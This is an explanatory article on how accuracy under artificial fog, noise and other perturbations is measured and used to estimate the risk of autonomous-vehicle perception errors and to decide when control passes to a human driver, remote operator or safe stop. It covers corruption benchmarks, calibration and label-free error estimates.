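# Using accuracy on perturbed data to assess the risk of autonomous systems and decide when to hand control to a person

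## What is being decided when a machine hands control to a person?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person directing each move. Examples include self-driving cars, drones and some surgical robots. Many of these machines use machine learning to interpret sensor data. Engineers fit a model, usually a neural network, to a large collection of examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Such models tend to make more errors in conditions unlike the examples. A common safeguard is deferral, in which the system passes a decision, or control of the vehicle, to a person when errors become likely. Medical screening software can also defer, by reading the images and referring the doubtful ones to a doctor.

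When an autonomous car approaches a junction with a stop sign, its software has to find the sign in the camera image early enough for the car to brake. As fog thickens, the sign's red fades towards grey and its edges blur, and at some density the software begins to miss it. The car's designers have to decide beforehand whether the car should then carry on, slow down, alert the driver or stop. To decide, they need to know which option leads to the least harm in that fog, at that junction, with whoever is available to help.

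### Why fog causes errors

Developers train a sign-finding model on labelled images, in which people have marked the signs. They hold some images back as test data and count how often the model gets those right. Both sets usually come from the same collection, so the result measures accuracy on images similar to the training images. Models make errors even on these. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field, that the best model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, reaches close to 91% accuracy on test images.

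Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Fog changes the inputs but not the correct answers, since a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign. A shift can also change the relation between input and correct answer. Suppose developers train a car to choose its actions in a city that allows right turns on a red light, and its owner moves to a city that forbids them. The camera image at the light is the same as before, but the correct action is different. Adding fog to old test images can't reveal this second kind of shift, because the altered images keep their old answers.

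Ferreira and colleagues reserve the term for changed inputs, which they divide into two kinds. Some changes affect how an image looks, as when a failing sensor adds noise or snow or darkness alters the scene. Others affect the objects themselves, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer meets people in winter coats, or a truck lies overturned across the road. Noise filtering or a backup sensor may help with the first kind but not with the overturned truck. Objects for which the model has no category are a separate case. A model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes, has no category for a dog, so whatever it outputs for a dog crossing the road is wrong.

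Waiting for real fog is slow, and testing in it is dangerous. Testers therefore add artificial fog of graded strengths to clear images whose correct answers they know, and count the correct outputs at each strength. The altered images are perturbed data, and the share of correct outputs is perturbed-data accuracy. For example, a model might find 98% of signs in clear images, 95% in light fog and 70% in dense fog. An average of the three would hide the 70% figure, which matters most to a driver in dense fog, so testers report accuracy for each type and strength of perturbation.

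At the junction itself nobody is there to label the image. The software does have a confidence score, the number a model attaches to its output to say how likely it is to be right. Many models that sort images into categories compute it with a formula called softmax. The network produces a raw number *z* for each category *i*, and the score is

score(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

so that the scores are all positive and sum to one. They look like probabilities, but nothing in the formula ties them to how often the model is right, and Ferreira and colleagues report that they often come out too high.

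Calibration is how closely such scores match the observed share of correct outputs. A well-calibrated model is correct on about nine in ten of the images to which it gives a score of 0.9. Calibration describes a group of images under given conditions, so it does not identify which outputs are wrong. A model that is well calibrated in sunshine may also be poorly calibrated in fog. Detection software typically scores only the objects it reports, so a sign it misses may produce no low score to warn of the error.

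For these reasons, developers often add a runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs or outputs during operation and flags any that shouldn't be trusted. For instance, it may compare the brightness and noise of each camera image with those of the training images, or check whether a detected object persists from one frame to the next. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some data unlike the training data is harmless and some familiar data is unsafe, so they would judge monitors by the wrong outputs they catch rather than by the unusual inputs they flag. For example, the software may still recognize a stop sign in light fog but miss one on a bright morning because a branch hangs across it.

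### Who has to respond

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which engineers designed a driving system. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the industry's standard terms, gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one neighbourhood in good weather. The developer commits to the system working within its domain, but the training images may not cover all of it. For example, a system whose domain includes light fog may never have trained on fog lit from behind by a low sun. Testing cannot cover every case either. Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a whole domain because it can produce so many different images.

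Who must act when the system cannot handle a situation depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that engineers and regulators generally cite, defines these levels. They apply to a feature while it is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip.

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who responds when the system cannot cope |
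|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The person | The person |
| 1, driver assistance | The person, with help on steering or speed | The person, who is already driving |
| 2, partial automation | The person, with help on steering and speed | The person, who is already driving |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | A person who must drive when prompted |
| 4, high automation | The system, within its design domain | The system, by reaching a safe stop |
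| 5, full automation | The system, wherever the trip leads | The system, by reaching a safe stop |

The important boundary for handovers lies between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the driver's job includes supervising the automation, as SAE International explained in slides for the US road-safety regulator, so in principle there is nothing to hand over. In practice, a driver whose car has steered itself for half an hour may be in much the same position as a level 3 user who gets a sudden prompt. The levels do not reflect this because they are based on the role designers intend for each party, regardless of what anyone actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control and still counts as the driver. The level therefore shows who is responsible for responding, but not whether that person is able to.

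A driver in the car is the oldest of the three fallbacks. Engineers call it a takeover when that person resumes control, whether after a request or on their own initiative. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a level 3 system that alerts the driver because a snowstorm has begun. In the table of roles that the law firm Simmons & Simmons reproduces in its *Level of Driving Automation*, the level 3 user must stay receptive to a request while the system drives, respond to it in good time, and decide whether and how to bring the car to a safe stop.

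A remote person can also help, either by assisting the vehicle or by driving it. AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, describes remote assistance as guidance or suggestions to the vehicle without direct control. The British standards body BSI (2023) states that it excludes the driving itself, the fallback, and any immediate safety-critical intervention. BSI defines remote driving as a person out of sight of the vehicle performing the driving task in real time. This difference affects the vehicle's automation level. An interview on the SAE standard in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, placed a driverless vehicle that needs remote driving to get past an obstacle at level 3, and one that needs only instructions at level 4. EU law makes a similar distinction. A report by DGITM (2024), the French transport directorate, quotes the EU regulation's rule that a "remote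 intervention operator" does not drive the vehicle. In practice, though, some fleets let their remote assistants briefly control the vehicle directly.

If a remote assistant cannot make safety-critical interventions, they cannot stop a car that is about to run a stop sign, so the vehicle has to make itself safe before it requests help. When it cannot continue and nobody takes over, it uses the third fallback, the minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. Under draft guidance for new United Nations rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The guidance lists stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot as possible outcomes. A UN forum approved the rules themselves, the first global ones for fully autonomous driving, in June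 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

Regulators have started to require a second fallback because people will sometimes not respond when asked to take control. China's mandatory standard requires a level 3 system to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition if the user fails to take over, which is stricter than leaving the safe stop to the user. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

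### Risk, and two ways to get a handover wrong

Risk is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. An error rate alone is therefore not a risk. For the stop sign, the calculation has three factors:

risk = P(the software misses the sign) × P(collision, given a miss) × severity of the collision

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software misses one sign in ten in dense fog, and that a miss causes a collision one time in a thousand at a farm crossing and one time in twenty at a busy junction. If the collisions are equally severe, the risk is fifty times as high at the busy junction, even though the software and the fog are the same. Ferreira and colleagues also cite work by Dreossi and colleagues in which an obstacle detector's errors threatened safety only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. For example, if the software misses a sign at 80 metres but detects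 it at 60, the miss does no harm to a car that can stop in 40.

Designers set a deferral threshold, the value of a score beyond which the system defers. The score might be a confidence level, a monitor's output or an estimate of risk, and it will sort some cases wrongly. In a false handover, the system defers in a case it would have handled correctly. The driver takes the wheel or the car stops in traffic unnecessarily, and after enough needless alerts a driver may stop taking them seriously. In a missed handover, the system errs and does not defer. A more cautious threshold reduces missed handovers but increases false ones, and no threshold eliminates both unless the score perfectly separates right outputs from wrong ones.

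A handover can count as correct on this scheme and still end badly. The two terms describe only what the machine would have done.

### From measured error to outcome

Six links connect a test on foggy images to whether a person is hurt, and each can fail even if the others hold.

1. Testers measure error on perturbed data. The artificial fog may not resemble real fog, which thickens with distance and scatters headlights.
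2. The system, in operation, estimates its error for present conditions. It may register light fog where the fog is dense, or nothing at all.
3. Engineers or software convert the error into risk. The error rate may be accurate and the traffic at the junction heavier than anyone assumed.
4. A threshold turns risk into a decision. Designers may set it too high or too low, or attach it to a quantity that tracks risk poorly; Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, proposed a limit on the amount of shift itself.
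5. The handover takes place. The alert may come too late, or the driver may not understand it.
6. The person, or the stopping manoeuvre, produces an outcome. The driver may not see the sign either.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating crashes that involve problems with several of these links. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, of Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based system that the driver must supervise. The cars have a degradation detector, in effect a runtime monitor for poor visibility. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until just before impact (links 2 and 5). It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected one. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detector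 might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA has not reached a final finding. It upgraded the inquiry in March 2026 and sent Tesla a follow-up letter in July. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for the time from the first appearance of an obstruction to its recognition, from recognition to alert, and from alert to disengagement. NHTSA adds that the drivers may not have known that the system had met conditions it could not handle, or that they had to intervene. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require the distance these cars drove in poor visibility, and NHTSA also suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting of the crashes.

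Suppose now that the first four links hold, so that the system defers in exactly the cases its designers intended. Call that set of cases *D*. The harm that deferral prevents is

benefit = Σ over *D* of (risk if the machine continues − risk under the fallback)

where the second term includes the danger of the transfer itself. The threshold decides which cases belong to *D* and does nothing else. If the fallback does worse than the machine in those cases, the sum is negative, and a better detector of machine errors does not by itself make it positive.

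In an invented example, the software would miss 100 stop signs in a thousand approaches through dense fog. A driver who has watched the road throughout would miss 50, so handing over control prevents 50 misses. A driver who looks up from a phone with a few seconds left might miss 150, so handing over at the same threshold adds 50. Experiments are needed to measure how long drivers take to regain control, but the comparison has to use drivers as they are at the moment of handover, in the fog that caused it. Their average record in all weather would be misleading because fog impairs human sight too. Stopping without human help has to be judged the same way, because a car stopped in its lane in dense fog has not run the stop sign, but the driver behind may not see it in time.

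## How is accuracy on perturbed data measured, and does it predict accuracy on the road?

Most tests of accuracy on perturbed data follow a pattern set for image classifiers by *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that damage ImageNet's test images in 15 ways, using types of noise, blur and weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each program has five strengths, so the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, contains 75 damaged copies of the test set.

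A tester runs a model on all 75 copies and counts its errors against the original labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the same corruptions because they wanted to know how models perform on corruptions they weren't trained on. Testers can perturb any labelled images. For example, a group at City, University of London used handwritten digits.

The count produces a grid with one error rate for each type and strength. To compare models on a single number, Hendrycks and Dietterich condensed the grid. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does), so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. With *E*(*s*, *c*) as the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption *c* at strength *s*, the corruption error is

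CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*), with *s* running from 1 to 5

and the average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE, usually written as a percentage. ResNet-50, a stronger network of the time, had an mCE of 76.7. Its corruption error was 66 for fog and 89 for frosted-glass blur, so in artificial fog it made about two-thirds as many errors as AlexNet. None of these figures is an error rate. Anyone who wants to know how often ResNet-50 fails in the densest fog has to go back to the grid.

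A model can also lower its mCE simply by being more accurate overall. ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing, so that only the increase in error counts. On that measure, progress from AlexNet to ResNet had brought almost no gain.

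The mean corruption error (mCE) gives all 15 types of corruption equal weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich began from the accuracy a model would have if corruptions occurred as often as they do in the world. Equal weighting makes the mCE less useful to carmakers, because a car's camera encounters changes in brightness every day and frosted glass hardly ever.

Driving researchers have adapted the method to their own tasks. In *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) cut single objects out of recorded traffic images and tested separately how accurately a network named each object and how accurately it drew a box around it. Heavy simulated rain did more harm to the naming, while heavy fog did more harm to the box. In heavy rain, naming accuracy could fall below 80% and the average box error could exceed ten pixels. A detector's accuracy in fog therefore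 needs at least two measures, because a car has to both identify a stop sign and locate it.

More recent benchmarks test whole driving systems. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) introduced RoboDriveBench, which corrupts recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of drives, and scores the path a system plans. It corrupts both camera images and point clouds from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance, and applies each environmental corruption at three strengths. Darkness applies only to the camera, because LiDAR supplies its own light. *PriorEye* (2026) applied five corruptions to camera images, including fingerprints and handprints on the lens. It also tested damage to stored images of the route, which the system uses alongside its live cameras. A version that relied on one kind of stored memory lost 19.6% of its driving score, and a version with two kinds lost 6.8%. Each of these benchmarks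 uses its own metric, so their scores cannot be compared with each other or with an mCE.

### Recorded frames and closed loops

In a test on recorded frames, the model's output does not affect later frames. If it steers too far left in one frame, the next frame still comes from the original drive, in which the car was in the middle of its lane. On a road, the car would by then be closer to the kerb, and the camera image would be slightly different, perhaps unlike any training image. A closed-loop test includes this effect, because the system's output moves the car and so determines its next input. Small errors can then accumulate or turn out not to matter, as when the software misses a sign in one frame but detects it in the next.

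Researchers usually close the loop in a simulator. CARLA, the most common one in this literature, comes with a driving score:

driving score = route completion × infraction score

Route completion is the share of the route that the car covers, and the infraction score starts at 1 and shrinks with each collision or traffic offence. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) uses the product of the two to compare systems on routes with a damaged camera, a damaged LiDAR or both, including damage stronger than any in training. This product suits research on driving better than research on deferral. A car that stops safely halfway because of thick fog scores at most 0.5, and so does a car that finishes the route but has enough collisions to halve its infraction score. Judging a system that defers therefore requires looking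 at the two factors separately.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) measured how much the results change when a system is driving a real car instead of processing a recording. The car, a Volkswagen Passat, drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre street with parked cars on one side. They used 72 perturbations and two driving systems. One system was a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, and the other detects obstacles with LiDAR and plans a path around them. They first applied the perturbations to a 128-second recording and measured how far the outputs moved from those on clean data. Then they applied the same perturbations to the live sensor streams while the car drove itself, starting at the highest strength and lowering it whenever a run failed.

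| Perturbation | Largest effect on recorded data | Result on the car at the highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: snowflakes | steering change 5.78 | steering too erratic to start |
| Camera: raindrops | steering change 1.88 | route completed |
| Camera: pixelation | steering change 0.39 | oversteered after 72% of the route |
| Camera: high-pass filter | steering change 0.10 | collision after 96% of the route |
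| LiDAR: random loss of points | 65% of detections kept | route completed |
| LiDAR: missing laser beams | 65% of detections kept | collision |
| LiDAR: uniform noise | 90% of detections kept | collision after 10% of the route |

(Steering change is the mean squared difference from the command on clean data.)

Results on the recording partly predicted failures on the road. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering change and the rate of failed runs was 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical order. For the LiDAR system, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. But the recording did not identify the worst hazards well. None of the five combinations of perturbation and strength that changed the camera system's steering most were among the five with the highest failure rates on the road. For the LiDAR system, two of the five combinations that caused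 the most lost detections were also among the five with the highest failure rates.

Lambertenghi and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the LiDAR collisions. During the drives, a parked car would sometimes disappear from the detections for a few frames and then return, and the planner had to keep driving without that information. These gaps don't show in the average, because the system still kept track of at least 94% of the vehicles within five metres.

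The study covers only one car and one street, and the camera network had trained on that same street. On recorded data, the study measured how far the output moved from the clean output rather than from a correct answer, so some of the changes may have been harmless. The camera fog was not tested on the road because the fog program took 288 milliseconds per image and live driving allowed 33. A simplified LiDAR fog, in which each point is kept with a probability that falls exponentially with distance, was fast enough, and the car collided at every strength tested.

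### The NIST stop-sign study

For the stop sign in fog there is a more specific test. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, working at NIST, the US standards institute, measured whether detectors find the sign early enough for the car to stop. "Early enough" depends on the stopping distance in metres:

stopping distance = *s* × *r* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 × *f*)

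Here *s* is speed in km/h, *r* is the reaction time in seconds and *f* is the friction between tyre and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. The constant 250 accounts for gravity and the units. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), the car travels 13.4 metres during a one-second reaction. On dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75), braking adds 12.4 metres, for a total of 25.84 metres. On wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25), braking adds 37.3 metres, for a total of 50.72 metres.

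In the CARLA simulations, a car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 mph while five detectors examined its camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. All five had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, rather than on driving data, so the results describe general-purpose detectors, not any car maker's tuned software. At each distance, the researchers averaged the five confidence scores for "stop sign", counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, and was supposed to stay at or above that level afterwards.

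That rule is strict, because if one detector misses the sign completely, the other four have to average 0.94. It is also based on confidence rather than the share of correct outputs, and the test doesn't establish that a mean score of 0.75 corresponds to any particular chance of being right. The test ran in a simulator but was not closed-loop, because the car kept its speed whatever the detectors reported.

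The first set of experiments had 972 scenarios. Five settings (cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's direction and height) had three values each, giving 243 combinations, and each combination ran with four degrees of obstruction, from a clear view to a fire engine parked behind the sign as camouflage. The second set added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and a wider choice of obstacles, including trees, graffiti and signs with altered colours. Vassilev and colleagues write that a significant portion of the scenarios went well, but they give no overall pass rate, so the study shows which conditions cause trouble but not how often trouble occurs.

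Among the weather settings, fog and the height of the sun mattered most. Confidence fell steadily as the fog thickened, with or without an obstruction, and YOLOv8's scores varied most in dense fog at night. An obstruction alone could lower confidence as much as bad weather did. In one scenario, a parked ambulance covered part of the sign in clear daylight. Average confidence was near zero at the 25.55-metre mark and passed 0.75 only about 13.5 metres from the sign. Since the car covers 13.4 metres in its one second of reaction time, it would have begun to brake as it reached the sign.

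With the same ambulance in heavy rain at night, confidence climbed to 0.68 at 16.6 metres, dropped to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. Vassilev and colleagues regard such a drop as a hazard in itself, because downstream software might release the brakes. In the second set, average confidence at the mark was 0.40 for a sign with altered contrast, texture and colour in clear weather, and 0.02 for a similar sign in dense fog and low sun.

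All the simulated runs used the same dry-road pass mark, even those in heavy rain, so the rain affected the camera's view but not the braking distance. A run counted as a pass if the detectors became confident at 30 metres, although by the study's own wet-road figure the car would stop about 20 metres beyond the sign. It is hard to say how many passes this affects, because friction on a wet road varies so much. The paper gives friction coefficients of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt, which by the same formula means stopping distances of 29 to 107 metres.

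The researchers also made two runs with a real vehicle, driven by a human, while a person stood in front of the sign. At 25 mph, none of the five detectors found the sign until the car was within its stopping distance of about 19 metres, and average confidence passed 0.75 only at around 13 metres. At 10 mph, they found the sign at 28 metres but lost it at about 10 metres, when confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15. They found it again at 7 metres, just before the 6-metre mark.

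Vassilev and colleagues conclude that the simulations reflect real perception accurately. Two runs support only the narrower conclusion that a partly hidden sign also delays detection outside the simulator. The runs did not test fog or rain, so the findings about weather depend on CARLA, whose weather effects the researchers themselves call notably simplified. CARLA's images also lack the motion blur of a real camera at speed.

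### Does artificial damage predict real damage?

Comparing models' accuracy on simulated fog with their accuracy on labelled photographs of real fog would show whether the first predicts the second. Researchers have made such comparisons for several real shifts in the data, and their results appear to conflict.

The largest of the early studies was discouraging. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet models through 213 test settings, some with artificial damage and some with unmodified photographs from new sources. They first dealt with the problem that better models tend to be better everywhere. For models without special training for robustness, accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy on a new set of photographs almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to this relation and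 counted only what a model achieves beyond it:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

They give the example of two models whose accuracy falls under a shift, one from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted data, but the first is more robust because its accuracy drops less.

They then asked whether models with high effective robustness to artificial corruptions also had it on ImageNetV2, a test set that Recht and colleagues had collected to reproduce the original. The correlation was 0.24, so one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Some individual corruptions, notably brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness on ImageNetV2 better than the average of all corruptions did, but models trained on brightness changes or blur gained little on the new photographs.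 Only training on far more data helped broadly, and the benefit was small. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6% to 7.5%.

Later work on street scenes was more encouraging. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that assign every pixel of an image to a category such as road or pedestrian. They compared performance on artificially damaged images with performance on ACDC, a collection of street photographs taken in real bad weather, and found that average performance on the two was strongly correlated. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same for ACDC and the mean over all corruptions, but adds little independent confirmation because it makes the same kind of comparison with the same photographs. It also reports results for individual corruptions. Performance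 on ACDC correlated strongly with performance on artificial snow, but only weakly with performance on artificial fog and brightness.

Part of the disagreement comes from the kinds of shift tested. ACDC contains the weather that the corruption programs imitate, whereas ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs that differ from the originals in ways that are hard to specify. The rest probably comes from the statistics. The ACDC comparisons correlate raw performance, and a model that labels streets well in good weather will tend to do well in both real and artificial bad weather. Taori and colleagues removed this effect before they looked for a correlation. Both results can therefore be right. A manufacturer choosing between two models for use in bad weather can get some guidance from artificial corruptions. But a high correlation does not show that a model with 70% accuracy in artificial fog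 will have 70% in real fog, because a correlation reflects how the models compare with one another and would be just as high if they all did 20 points worse in real fog.

Fog is the standard example of a condition in which cars need help, but in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, accuracy on synthetic fog was among the poorer predictors of accuracy in real bad weather. That comparison used all of ACDC, which also contains night and snow images, so synthetic fog might predict accuracy in real fog better.

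Artificial damage may be more useful for training than for prediction. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their camera network on perturbed images, then tested the original and retrained networks on the street, three times each in four real adverse conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, raindrops and low sun. The original network failed in 11 of its 12 runs, and the retrained one completed all 12. The perturbations did not need to look realistic to help. The experiment was small and used a familiar street, but it suggests that Taori and colleagues' negative finding about training does not extend to conditions that resemble the artificial damage.

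### What no filter can add

As with the ban on right turns at a red light, perturbed images cannot show how a car will handle a closed lane, because the correct answer for each image is the same as it was before the perturbation. When a road crew closes a lane, the air may be clear and every cone easy to see, but the scene is arranged differently and the correct response has changed. The car now has to cross a painted line that it normally shouldn't cross. Adding fog or noise to a photograph of an open lane doesn't create that situation, however strong the effect. A model could score 100% on every cell of a corruption grid and still drive into the cones, and driverless fleets have had trouble in construction zones.

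A simulator can go further than a filter because the tester can add new objects to the scene, as the NIST study did with its ambulances and trees. The car failed the ambulance scenario by more than ten metres in clear weather, a failure that a weather test alone would have missed. The objects made the sign harder to see, but the right action was still always to stop at it.

Each added factor multiplies the number of scenarios to test. Six factors gave Vassilev and colleagues 972 scenarios, and a seventh with three values would have made it 2,916. They recommend sampling scenarios at random, or concentrating on conditions where detectors perform poorly, instead of running every combination. Both methods reduce the testing needed to explore the listed factors, but neither adds a factor that the testers did not think of, such as a worker waving traffic through against a red light.

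## Can a system estimate its own error rate when nobody labels the data?

Developers can count a model's errors on perturbed images because people labelled the originals. On the road, a car's camera records tens of thousands of images an hour, and nobody labels the signs in them. A fleet operator can pay people to label some of the images later, but by then the conditions that affected the model, such as fog, will have passed. During the drive, the system has to estimate its error rate from older, labelled images (the source data) and the unlabelled images it is receiving (the target data).

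The simplest approach is to assume that the error rate from testing still holds. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested this assumption on 12 ImageNet models. On average, it was off by 23 percentage points on photographs and drawings from new sources and by 33 points on artificially corrupted images. Other approaches use the model's confidence scores, agreement between several models, or reweighted examples from the old labeled data.

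### Averages and thresholds of confidence

Suppose a model names the sign in each of ten labelled images taken in clear air and ten unlabelled images taken in fog. Real estimates use thousands of images, but ten of each are enough to follow the arithmetic. The scores are invented.

| Images | Confidence scores, highest first | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, labelled | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 | 2 (at 0.88 and 0.55) |
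| Foggy, unlabelled | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.86, 0.81, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.49 | unknown |

The simplest method is to average the model's confidence scores. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. The scores on the foggy images average 0.772, so the estimated error is 22.8%. But the scores on the clear images average 0.865, while the model got only 80% of those images right, so it is overconfident even in good conditions.

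Guillory and colleagues proposed a correction that uses the change in confidence:

estimated error = source error + (average confidence on source − average confidence on target)

In the example this gives 0.20 + (0.865 − 0.772), or 29.3%. The correction cancels the overconfidence as long as the overconfidence is equally large in both conditions. Guillory and colleagues compared the method with several standard measures of distance between two sets of images. They fitted each measure to artificial shifts, but most then failed to predict accuracy on natural shifts, where even the plain average of the scores did better. The difference of confidences, fitted in the same way, cut the prediction error on natural shifts by nearly half. Researchers still compare new estimators with it, as *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026)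 does for radar.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count scores instead of averaging them. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has two steps. With *s*(*x*) as the score of image *x*, choose a threshold *t* on the labelled source data so that

share of source images with *s*(*x*) < *t* = share of source images that the model gets wrong

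and then apply the same threshold to the target data:

estimated error = share of target images with *s*(*x*) < *t*

The model got two of the ten clear images wrong, so two clear scores must fall below the threshold. Any threshold between 0.70 and 0.80, such as 0.75, works. Four of the foggy scores are below 0.75, so the estimated error is 40%. The three methods give about 23%, 29% and 40% for the same foggy images, and the scores alone don't show which is closest to the true error.

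The threshold method has given the best estimates in experiments where the true accuracy was known. On corrupted ImageNet images, Garg and colleagues found that its estimates were off by 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7.9 for the difference of confidences and 8.5 for the plain average. All three methods did much worse when familiar categories contained unfamiliar kinds of object, as would happen if a model learned "vehicle" from cars and vans and was then shown tractors. Across four such tests, the average error was 10 to 20 points for the threshold and 21 to 29 for the difference of confidences.

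Estimates were also far off on natural shifts in more recent tests. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that the difference of confidences misestimated accuracy by 11.7 points on one group of 83 artificial shifts, and by 6.1 points when the researchers corrected each category separately. On a group of 12 natural shifts, thresholded confidence was off by 35.6 points, and by 27.4 points when corrected by category.

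All of these methods fail if a shift raises confidence and error together. Suppose the fog clears and the car enters a town where shops hang red octagonal advertising boards. The boards are large and sharp, so the model classifies them as stop signs with high confidence. If five of ten new images show these boards, the confidence scores might be 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.72. Only one score is below 0.75, so the error estimate from thresholded confidence is 10%. The estimate from average confidence is 5.7%, and the estimate from the difference of confidences is 12.2%. The true error is 50% if the model gets only the boards wrong. All three estimates are lower than the model's 20% error in clear air, so a system relying on them would become less cautious even though its error rate had more than doubled.

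Garg and colleagues describe a milder failure of their own method. They built an artificial task with one feature that always indicates the right answer and another that is only correlated with it. The method still estimates accuracy well when that correlation strengthens or weakens, but it can overestimate accuracy when the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values in the new data.

### Calibration as the shift grows

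How well these estimates work depends on what a shift does to calibration. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this with 16 types of image corruption at five strengths. They sorted each model's outputs into groups by confidence score and computed

calibration error = Σ over groups (share of outputs in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

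If a model gives a group of images scores around 0.9 and is right on 70% of them, that group contributes a gap of 0.2, weighted by its size.

Calibration got worse with every method as the corruption got stronger. On ImageNet, the median calibration error over all the corrupted test sets was 0.102 for an ordinary network. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, chosen on clean labelled data, before the softmax formula turns them into scores. It lowered the median to 0.072, but the error was still above 0.129 for a quarter of the corrupted sets. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of ten separately trained networks, had a median error of 0.032, and its error exceeded 0.053 for only a quarter of the sets. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but a car would still have to run five networks instead of one.

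In a test on online advertising data, temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on data like the training data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), current models stay well calibrated on corrupted ImageNet images that make older networks overconfident. Average confidence might therefore be a fair estimate of such a model's accuracy in fog. But the improvement isn't universal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested recent models for satellite images under artificial cloud. At one cloud level, a model's calibration error was 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images left it at 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat. Replacing the model's last stage with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that tends to be less certain on inputs unlike its training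 data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud with little change in accuracy.

Developers therefore have to measure calibration for their own model in the weather where they will use it. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) examines driving detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes, testing both their detections and their confidence scores in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

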